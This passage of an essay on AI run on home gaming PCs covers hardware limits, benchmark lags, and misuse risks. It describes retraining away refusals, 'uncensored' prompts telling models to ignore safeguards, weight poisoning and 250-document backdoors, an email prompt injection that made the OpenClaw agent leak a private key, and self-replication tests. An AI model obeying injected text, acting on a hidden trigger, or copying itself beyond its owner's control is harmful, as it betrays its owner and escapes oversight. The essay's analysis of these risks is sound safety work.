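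GLM-5.2 would run tolerably fast from system memory, but hardly any gaming PC has the 377 GB it would need. An owner could leave the weights on a solid-state drive instead, but if the drive read 7 GB per second, each token would take nearly three seconds and a 20,000-token answer would take about 16 hours. Few people would find that useful, but someone planning an attack over many months might put up with it.

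### A larger model on an ordinary card

Strata, a project that uses these methods, runs a 125-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a PC with a 12 GB graphics card, 32 GB of system memory and about 80 GB of free storage. Williams tried it in October (*AI On Your Gaming PC*, 2026).

At 4 bits per weight, the model would need about 63 GB, more than the graphics card and system memory hold together. Strata keeps the most-used experts on the card and normally holds the full set of 24,576 experts in system memory. It leaves a lookup table of about 29 GB on the solid-state drive, reading entries as needed.

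Strata also uses speculative decoding, in which a fast part of the model proposes several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. When the proposals are right, one round of reading produces several tokens, so the PC can exceed the simple ceiling. According to the project's own figures, an RTX 5070 produces 50 to 90 tokens per second this way.

Williams had some trouble installing the software. The model got many facts about his own magazine right but made mistakes about who had founded it and who wrote for it. More time to reason mostly changed which facts it got wrong. It did better at finding faults in code and at planning how to adapt a compiler (software that turns code into a working program) to a new machine.

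Strata lets a skilled owner run a larger model at home than the graphics card's own memory can hold, but not GLM-5.2, which is six times as large.

### Measuring the lag

The best measurement of the lag for home-runnable models is still Epoch AI's estimate from August 2025, which put it at 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI first worked out the largest model that each generation of NVIDIA's top gaming card could hold. It then found the best open-weight models within that size, drew one trend line through their scores and another through those of the best models of any kind, and measured the average time between the lines. It did this for four measures:

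| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult multiple-choice science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests | 6.3 months |

On GPQA Diamond, for example, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024. EXAONE 4.0 32B, a model from the South Korean company LG that can run on a home gaming PC, scored 74% in July 2025.

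The four results are not fully independent, because the Intelligence Index included both sets of multiple-choice questions. The estimated lag could also be too long or too short. Epoch AI left out models that need system memory, so methods like Strata's would shorten the lag somewhat. But Epoch AI's allowance of 8,000 tokens favors home PCs, since longer work leaves less memory for the model. The scores also came from outside testers and developers, who may not have tested the 4-bit version an owner would run.

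The main reason to expect a longer lag in practice is that developers may tune models for particular tests, as Epoch AI warned. When a developer trains a model on thousands of problems that closely resemble a well-known test, its score on that test rises faster than its other abilities. LM Arena, where people write their own questions, showed the longest lag, which fits this explanation, though users' preferences are also an imperfect measure.

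As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, included no newer measurement for gaming cards. The newer figures are for open-weight models of any size. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months it had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

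The May figure comes from a different method, so the difference between it and the home figure isn't meaningful. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date when the best model in the world was not clearly better. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if its deficit was within the statistical uncertainty. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Epoch AI also left out closed models that their developers had not released for public testing, which would hide part of the gap.

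Tuning for tests affects the large models too. Developers can practise for public tests but cannot see the questions in private ones. In 2026, open-weight models of any size trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests, compared with 4 to 6 months on public tests. Part of the difference may arise because some testers, to keep their questions secret, used outside hosting companies, whose copies of open-weight models can perform slightly worse than the originals. But such a small loss in performance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

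The private tests compared much larger models, so doubling the home figure in the same way, to a lag of one to two years, would be a guess. Epoch AI suspects that small models suffer more from tuning, but the size of any such effect is unknown.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more optimistic about open-weight models. They chose tests suited to each period of AI development and measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began it. Matching OpenAI's first reasoning model took 8.5 months. In the latest period, which they say began with the first reliable AI agents in late 2025, open-weight models took 4.8 months to match one leading closed model and 6 months to match another. They think the time roughly halves with each period. Epoch AI's average lag can still have grown slightly, because closed models keep improving while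 open-weight models catch up with the first closed model of each period. Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they prefer Fable for their daily work.

### The best home-runnable models in late 2026

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* ranked models of roughly the size that a top gaming card can hold. The scores below are from its new Progress Index, which combines results from many tests and adjusts for each test's difficulty.

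| Model | Developer | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige | 33 billion | 16.5 GB | 306 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 303 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B | Institute of Foundation Models | 36 billion (4 billion used) | 18 GB | 281 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | 30 billion | 15 GB | 267 |
| K2 Horizon 7B | Institute of Foundation Models | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 263 |
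| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 31 billion | 15.5 GB | 254 |

The scores rank these models against each other but don't measure how far they trail frontier models. The 7-billion-parameter model is perhaps the most surprising entry, because it nearly matches Muse Glimmer and would fit on a cheap 8 GB graphics card.

Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 when it reasons at length before answering, but 262 with reasoning switched off, about the same as the 7-billion-parameter model. Much of a small model's ability therefore comes from this reasoning text, which takes time to write and fills the graphics card's memory.

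In August, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that Qwen3.8 27B was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many parameters and had come out two months earlier. On that index, a model that fits on a gaming card had almost caught up with what was probably the best open-weight model of any size in June. Artificial Analysis changed the index in September, so later scores are not comparable with these.

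### What small models still do badly

Models with the same index score can have very different strengths. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B matched the medium setting of GPT-5, which had been OpenAI's leading model eight months earlier. But on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and GPT-5 scored −10. Gemma 4 31B scored −45. A negative score means that a model gave more wrong answers than right ones.

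Size seems to be the main reason for the gap. A larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30, and Artificial Analysis concluded that small models cannot catch up just by reasoning for longer. Longer reasoning can help a model work out a mathematical proof, but not recall the date of an obscure battle. An owner can partly make up for this by letting the model search the web or giving it reference books, though she then has to find trustworthy sources, and the text takes up working memory.

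Small models do much better at tasks where they can try something, see the result and try again. Qwen3.5 27B scored 55 to GPT-5's 46 on a group of tests that involve acting on a computer over many steps. Gemma 4 31B completed 36% of a set of difficult command-line tasks, compared with 27% for GPT-5 at its low setting.

A home PC can still struggle with long tasks because its graphics card may have far too little memory for a model's full context window, the amount of text the model can consider at once. Qwen3.8 27B has a 256,000-token window, and filling it would take more than 200 GB with the kind of cache Epoch AI assumed. A more compact cache needs less memory, sometimes far less, but the owner may still have to shorten the record of earlier work during the task, and the model may then repeat things it has already tried.

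Long reasoning also takes longer at home. Qwen3.5 27B produced 98 million tokens of output on Artificial Analysis's full set of tests. A PC producing 112 tokens per second, working on one answer at a time, would need ten days to do the same. Gemma 4 31B used only 39 million tokens, which would take four days at the same speed, but it scored three points lower. A data centre can split the work among many machines and finish it in an afternoon.

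These weaknesses matter more for some kinds of misuse than for others. A small model may give a confident wrong answer to someone who needs an exact, little-known fact. But someone who needs a program can run it to see whether it works, and ask the model to fix it if it doesn't.

### Forecasts

Forecasts for home hardware mostly assume that developers will keep fitting more ability into fewer parameters, as they have done very quickly so far. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that could run on Apple's most expensive laptop, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. The best model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The laptop could hold about four times as much as an RTX 5090, so the scores don't apply to gaming PCs, but they show how much a computer's AI can improve without any new memory. The article describes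 the rise as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 on the index doesn't mean twice the ability of a score of 10.

Osman, whose company helps people run their own models, predicted in 2026 that one RTX 5090 would run a model smaller than GLM-5.2 but with similar abilities in about 18 months, by late 2027. GLM-5.2 itself will never fit on the card. His prediction relies on the densing law, a pattern researchers found by examining 51 open-weight models. They found that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halved about every three and a half months.

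To fit on the card, a model like GLM-5.2 would have to shrink from 753 billion parameters to about 40 billion, a factor of 19. That takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 halvings, or about 15 months at this rate. Osman therefore has some reason to call his estimate conservative.

The law is based on five tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and writing short programs, given to models that had completed only the first stage of training. It may not hold for long projects or for obscure facts, where model size seems to matter most. If "like GLM-5.2" means a similar score on the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B had nearly met the forecast by August 2026, more than a year early. That score doesn't show whether Qwen3.8 27B can do everything GLM-5.2 can.

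Pateder makes a bolder forecast for ordinary laptops in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*. He extends past trends on the Intelligence Index to estimate when a model as capable as Fable 5 could run on a basic MacBook Air. He assumes that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier and that smaller models follow them at a steady pace. He doesn't account for improvements in laptops, which makes the forecast more cautious. But his dates are for matching Fable 5's test scores, and he expects models to need another 6 to 12 months to match it in real work. The forecast would fail if developers stopped publishing their best small models.

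Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that human-level AI could run on a single gaming graphics card. He based this on how much computation the human brain seems to need for thinking and learning, and he expected such an AI to work more like a brain than today's language models do. Nobody has yet found such a method, so progress in small language models is little evidence for or against his estimate. If he is right, the first people to find the method might not need a data centre, and the adaptation buffer for home PCs could be very short.

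### Who owns the cards

All these calculations are for expensive hardware. The RTX 5090 went on sale at $1,999 in January 2025. Since late 2025, a worldwide shortage of memory chips has raised the prices of graphics cards and system memory. A few manufacturers supply nearly all the world's memory chips, and companies building AI data centres can outbid people who want a gaming PC. In December 2025 Micron, one of the largest manufacturers, announced that it would close its consumer memory business to serve bigger customers. Osman says that even the RTX 3090, which NVIDIA launched in 2020, now sells for more than its original price. The shortage also affects methods like Strata's, because they replace memory on the card with memory elsewhere in the PC.

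Few people own the best cards. In 2025, Valve's monthly survey of computers using Steam, its online game shop, found an RTX 5090 in well under 1% of them, and most had a card with less than 12 GB of memory. Valve had reported 132 million monthly users in 2021. If 0.5% of that number had an RTX 5090, that would be about 660,000 people. If 30% had a card with at least 12 GB, the minimum for Strata, that would be about 40 million. Software that needs less memory can therefore add far more potential users than sales of the top card do.

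These numbers matter more for defence than for attack. A would-be attacker who doesn't own a suitable card can buy one, and even at double the price it would cost less than many second-hand cars. But well-meaning owners can only hope to contain him if their tools are as good as his, and most of them would now need a new graphics card first.

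## Whom a home system obeys

Owning a graphics card fast enough to run an AI doesn't guarantee that the AI will do what its owner wants. It might keep some of its developer's limits and refuse her, or it might end up working for a stranger. It might also obey her so completely that it would help with a crime. Each possibility affects the argument about misuse, because both sides assume that home systems serve their owners, whether those owners are good or bad.

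### Refusals that owners can remove

Late in a model's training, after it has learned most of what it knows, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The model learns not to give dangerous answers but keeps most of the knowledge behind them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers who compared such late changes to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

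Someone who holds the weights can retrain the model, at little cost, until it stops refusing. People without the skill to do this can use altered copies that others publish. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have been altered this way. Retraining a model on harmless text, such as a company's documents, may also weaken or remove its refusals without the owner noticing.

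Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge of dangerous subjects from finished models, has not lasted much better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite studies that reversed it by retraining models on fewer than 100 examples. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise concludes that current unlearning fails after a few steps of hostile retraining.

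Refusals probably still discourage people who act on impulse and owners who never change the model they downloaded. They protect much less against someone willing to spend months preparing an attack, who is also the person most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data because a model cannot recall what it never learned. They trained several models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, few enough to run on an ordinary gaming card.

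Their filter had two stages. First, software searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and accepted the 91% or so that contained few or none of them. A small language model, trained partly on documents that experts had labelled, could then examine the rest and approve the harmless ones. For the first and much longer part of training, the researchers skipped this second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the total. For the last part, they tried both approaches, and using the second stage reduced the share discarded from about 9% to 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

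The researchers tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about subjects close to bioweapons work but fairly harmless in themselves. On the existing test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably suffer.

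The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly defeated another safeguard that had been added after training.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 training steps is not many, since anyone able to run a hundred can run thousands more for little extra money. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material. The set of documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. A group with the expertise to assemble it would also need the model's help less.

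Filtering does not stop a model from using information its owner supplies. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. This is a serious limitation on a home PC, where an owner can add a library of scientific papers to make up for a small model's poor memory. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it himself, but a model might still explain a passage he didn't understand or combine it with others. A second safeguard made the models worse at using dangerous passages, but none of the tested defences withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

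Filtering also removes a model's knowledge, not its willingness to cause harm. A model needs no rare facts to write a threatening letter, and other researchers who filtered out offensive text did not reliably get better-behaved models. Computer security poses a different problem, because defenders need to know much of what attackers know. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can remove what helps attackers while keeping what helps defenders. They also mention a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss in which filtering did not work, so the results may depend heavily on how a developer filters.

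#### Removable modules

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who need it, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive. The technology company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, has tested a way to get both from one round of training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small module to the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but the training mostly changes the weights in the virology module. The developer can later delete that module, which removes most of the model's knowledge of virology.

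Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised programming. Each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, so one round of training gives 16 possible models. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and the resulting model resisted retraining about as well as one trained on filtered data. A model that had gone through unlearning recovered nearly all of the removed knowledge when retrained.

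The modules worked better than filtering when half the training data had no subject labels. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it. The virology module still learned more from unlabeled virology papers than the other modules did, so deleting it left less of that knowledge in the model than filtering did.

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei mentioned this research as possibly promising for open-weight models. A developer could publish the weights without the sensitive modules and keep the full model for vetted laboratories. But if the developer ever published the full model, or someone stole it, people could keep using those modules indefinitely.

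The results are also preliminary. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help someone do anything. Larger models lost a larger share of what they would have known about a deleted subject, but they still knew more about it than smaller models did. Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate the two. A model without its virology module could probably still use a virology textbook, as the filtered models did.

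Both methods work only if the developer chooses to use them, and neither changes the models that people have already downloaded. For now, an owner who wants a home system without its developer's limits can usually get one.

### Fitting a model to one person

Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it good at serving a particular person. To tailor it, an owner usually starts with written instructions, which the software places before every conversation. These might include her job, how blunt she wants the answers to be, and which folders the AI must leave alone. The instructions work immediately, and she can change them in a minute. But they share the model's limited working memory with all the other text it is processing, so it may stop following them during a long task.

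The software can also store notes about earlier conversations. When the user asks something new, it searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the text the model reads. The system can then take a user's penicillin allergy into account months after she mentioned it, though the model's weights have not changed. If somebody else edits the notes, the advice may change.

Further training does change the weights. She could train the model on a few hundred of her own letters until it writes as she does. Training can also teach a model things the trainer didn't intend. Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers had trained them to write insecure code.

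Even with all of this, the system may not understand what she wants. Before she downloaded the model, its developer had probably trained it to favor the kinds of answers that the company's human raters preferred. Bengio and colleagues note that such ratings can be inconsistent or systematically flawed. Her own notes and letters add to the raters' preferences but don't fully replace them.

A malicious owner can personalise a system in the same ways. If he succeeds, he has an assistant tailored to his plans, equipment and the limits of his skill.

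### Obeying the law as well as the owner

Many people would not want an AI that helps with any crime, but they also would not want a company to decide what their AI may do. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents should be loyal to their users only within the law. They define an agent as a system that can do anything on a computer as well as a human expert. They contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever doing so helps their users and they expect to get away with it. A competent henchman would refuse many crimes, but only because its user might get caught.

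O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's values because elected legislatures make it, people can look it up, and courts settle arguments about what it means. Older proposals of this kind assumed programmers would have to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions directly.

*Law-Following AI* would not necessarily make agents obey every law. It focuses on the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and the basic law on injuring other people. Its case is strongest for governments, because a human official may refuse an illegal order, but a government staffed by AI henchmen would have nobody to refuse it. The paper leaves open when the law should require private users to use law-following agents too.

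The proposal would stop only some harmful requests to home systems. An agent that respected the law would refuse to break into a hospital's network, but it might still help a man who meant to harm his former wife find her address, since searching public records can be legal. O'Keefe and colleagues also focus on what agents do rather than what chatbots write. An offline model that explains a laboratory technique takes no action outside the PC, and the explanation may be legal.

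The owner's control of the weights is a bigger obstacle. The model's respect for the law would be a trained disposition, much like a refusal, and the owner could train it away. That would probably be easier than adding knowledge the model lacks, because the owner would not have to teach it any difficult science.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents. One of their sample rules would forbid anyone from knowingly possessing an agent that isn't law-following, with some exceptions, and they suggest that possessing the weights could count as possessing the agent. Police who found such a model while investigating a suspected terrorist would then have grounds to act before an attack, although they would first need a reason to search the suspect's PC.

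O'Keefe and colleagues do not think punishment after the event would be enough. Illegal behaviour by an agent may be hard to detect, its cause may be hard to prove, and the person responsible may be unable to pay. For the most serious uses, they would rather test agents before anyone deploys them. They also raise the possibility of technical barriers that keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. Neither measure would reach someone who alters a downloaded model at home without having it tested or renting computers. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that strict limits on possessing powerful agents could create new risks, and that badly designed approval rules could seriously restrict personal liberty.

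Respect for the law could still be a useful default. An owner who asks her agent to collect information from websites may not know which methods are illegal, and would be glad if it avoided them. The default would protect the many people who don't want to break the law, but it would not stop a determined owner who controls the weights.

### Systems that serve someone else

An owner can also lose control of her system without noticing. In SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers from the security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days looking for computers whose AI models anyone on the internet could use. They searched for Ollama, a program that runs AI models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet.

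Scans found 175,108 exposed computers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared in only one scan, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. It is hard to tell how many of the computers were in people's homes. By one classification, 56% were on fixed telecom networks, which include home internet services. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, and the same share belonged to the largest cloud companies. But most of the models were small enough to run on home PCs. The most common had 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most used 4-bit weights.

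A stranger who finds such a computer can use its AI while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half of the exposed systems could also use tools, for example to run code or call other programs. With these tools, the stranger might reach the owner's files or send malicious traffic that seems to come from an ordinary household.

The researchers could read the standing instructions of about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity, according to a January 2026 Reuters report carried by Newsmax. That is about 2% of all the models observed, but nobody knows how common harmful instructions were among the rest. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 computers, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" instructions that tell a model to ignore its safeguards.

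These percentages don't measure how many home users are malicious. The study covered only systems that someone had left open, which a careful criminal would be unlikely to do. A curious owner or a novelist may also write an instruction that could enable harm. Still, more than nine in ten of the visible instructions raised no such concern, which fits Howard's view that most people are not "Bad Guys".

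The problem may have grown since. The security firm Cyera estimated in May 2026 that about 300,000 Ollama servers were exposed, according to NewMaxx (2026). Cyera had just disclosed a flaw that let strangers read parts of an exposed computer's memory, including other users' conversations and the keys to online accounts. Ollama had released a fix in February without describing it as a security update, so many owners did not know they needed it.

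The study also supports the worry that separately owned computers would run copies of the same few models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common model families by every count the researchers used.

#### Poisoned weights

A system on a PC kept off the internet can still serve someone other than its owner if that person has tampered with the model, as ProjectDiscovery did with Qwen. In July 2026 the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned a model with only ten examples, for less than $100.

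An attacker can also plant material for a developer's software to collect as training data. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model misbehave when given a particular phrase, even though large models are trained on far more text than small ones. The owner could then download the genuine file, check its signature, and still get the hidden fault, because a signature only shows who published the model.

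#### Agents that outsiders mislead

A personal agent has to read text that other people wrote when it summarises email, compares prices on websites or sorts invoices. Someone who wants to control the agent can put instructions in that text and hope the agent treats them as its owner's. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Early in 2026, Matvey Kukuy, the head of the AI company Archestra, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage its owner's messages, files and accounts, to demonstrate the problem. He emailed instructions to an inbox the agent could read, then asked it to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key, a secret code used to prove identity, from the computer it was running on. It did so because it failed to tell its owner's wishes from a stranger's, not because it had turned against its owner.

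Companies have made such attacks harder, but many still succeed. In developers' reports on major models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time, according to Bengio and colleagues. The success rate had been falling slightly, so newer models may do better. A home system may still be at a disadvantage, because its owner has to install and maintain the protections that a company would provide. She can reduce the danger by requiring her approval before the agent sends a message or spends money, as Buterin does, though constant approval requests mean the agent saves her less work.

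#### Models that copy themselves

A system that copied itself to another computer could escape its owner's control. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could make a working copy of themselves without human help. Some used models with only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good gaming PC.

Making a copy in a test environment is much easier than keeping one running on other people's computers. In the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), leading models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running. The paper concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. AI agents have become much more capable since those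 models of early 2025, however. A home-runnable model could also spread to more computers than a very large one, because its file is smaller and it runs on common hardware.

These tests measured whether a system could copy itself, so they provide little evidence of how often one would do so against its owner's wishes. For most owners today, a misleading email is probably the more immediate danger.

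### How many systems would really follow their owners

No study has measured what share of home systems reliably do what their owners intend, and it cannot be calculated from the figures for exposed computers. The share also depends on how people use the systems. An owner who downloads an untampered model and uses it offline can expect it to follow most of her requests as well as it is able. If it refuses, she can usually replace it with a version that won't. It seems reasonable to treat nearly all such systems as roughly obedient, including those of the few owners who want to do harm.

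Systems that read email, browse the web and act on what they find may follow their owners in ordinary use, but the evidence does not justify expecting any of them to do so reliably when a skilled outsider tries to mislead them. We can therefore count on almost none of them to be individually aligned in the strict sense, although many will never meet such an attacker.

This difference makes it harder for good owners to contain bad ones. Someone planning a biological attack can ask his system for advice while keeping it offline, where hostile messages can't reach it. A defender's system has to examine suspicious files, network traffic and strangers' messages to be useful, which gives the attacker many chances to mislead it. Even if both run the same model, the attacker's copy might obey him more reliably than the defender's copy obeys her.

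## Attack and defence in computer security

If attackers and defenders can all download the same model, both sides can use it to look for flaws in software. Who gains from it depends not only on its skill at hacking, but also on how many flaws each side finds, how fast somebody repairs them, and how many people install the repairs.

### A program with ten flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled what happens as attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws in a program. An attacker gains a zero day, which is a flaw that the program's developers and users don't yet know about, by finding one that the defenders have missed. The model treats everyone with an interest in repairing the program as a single group of defenders.

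Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, each at random. The defenders have then missed a share (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect this many zero days:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) ÷ *N*

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds two, the attacker can expect 2 × 8 ÷ 10 = 1.6 zero days, which are flaws he has found and the defenders have missed. If each side finds five, he can expect 2.5. But if each finds eight, the number drops back to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, he has none. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defenders after that.

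Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern to hold under more realistic assumptions. For example, defenders do better if they and the attackers tend to find the same flaws, and automated tools may make such overlap more common. An attacker and a defender who run copies of the same model could easily find many of the same flaws. Reliance on a few models is a weakness when those models share a fault, but here it would help the defenders.

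The model also leaves out the new flaws that programmers add all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders will have a clear advantage over attackers only if their tools find the great majority of flaws faster than new ones appear. Developers have one advantage, because they can search a program before they release it. If they fix a flaw then, users don't have to install a repair.

If everyone had capable AI at home, there would be many attackers rather than one. Suppose defenders have fixed eight of the ten flaws, and twenty attackers each have an independent 10% chance of finding any particular flaw. A single attacker would find 0.2 zero days on average. But the chance that at least one of the twenty finds a given remaining flaw is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, so together they would probably find both.

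The same calculation applies to defenders. Twenty well-meaning owners, each with the same 10% chance of finding any given flaw, would together find about 88% of the flaws, and a thousand would find almost all of them. Each owner who reports a flaw helps everybody who uses the program. This is the strongest support for Altman's view that many good owners can contain a few bad ones. But it requires the good owners to spend time looking for flaws and somebody to act on their reports.

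### Repairs that nobody installs

Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defenders have found it. In practice, the finder still has to tell the program's maintainers, who have to write and publish a fix that every user then has to install, and any of these people may be slow.

A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. If the owner of a device installs only a share *q* of the repairs, the attacker can expect *A* × (1 − *qD* ÷ *N*) flaws that still work on it. For the program with ten flaws, the results are as follows:

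| Flaws that each side finds | Usable flaws if the owner installs every repair | If she installs half | If she installs none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

As attackers and defenders both get better tools, the attacker's position eventually worsens if every patch is installed, but keeps improving if only half are. Defenders' discoveries don't protect a device that never gets updates, and may make it less safe, because publishing a patch reveals the flaw to attackers.

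Many devices are close to the case in the last column. A specialist quoted in SecureWorld expects cheap open-weight hacking tools to do the most damage to industrial controls and connected devices, such as old security cameras, door-access panels and the heating systems of large buildings. Companies monitor and repair their office networks, but they often don't know which of these devices they own, and seldom update them.

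*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which is about organisations that are slow to improve their security, makes a related criticism of Garfinkel and Dafoe's result. More investment on both sides can favour defence only if companies actually invest. If attackers adopt AI and a small water company doesn't, the attackers gain, however good the available defensive tools are.

### How far open-weight models trail

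In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking. AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, each of which may have been the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a program does without its source code, or breaking weak encryption. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

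- 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 were for apprentices with roughly one to three years in the field.
- 19 were for practitioners with three to ten years.
- 8 were for experts with more than ten years.

Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable closed models of February, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

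The second part tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. AISI's experts built simulated company networks with security flaws. The one AISI describes in detail, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to attack. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the attack. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. It matched Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model when it was released. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because they lost track of what they were doing in a long task. AISI gives this second part less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

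AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. Its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months. CAISI's separate tests of GLM-5.2 also found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports the lower figure.

The cost fell by much more than the lag did. At the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attack run cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that each task cost $15.17 with Opus 4.6 compared with $6.12 with GLM-5.2, and $12.50 with Opus 4.5 compared with $0.28 with V4-Pro.

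For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could therefore make about seventy with V4-Pro. This is a huge advantage in AISI's simulation, where failed attempts had no consequences because the networks had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Seventy clumsy attempts would probably alert somebody on a well-defended network, but might go unnoticed on a badly defended one.

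AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the leap that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 the following month.

### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders because the model was skilled at building exploits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that an open-weight model had reached a similar level. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models in isolated test environments.

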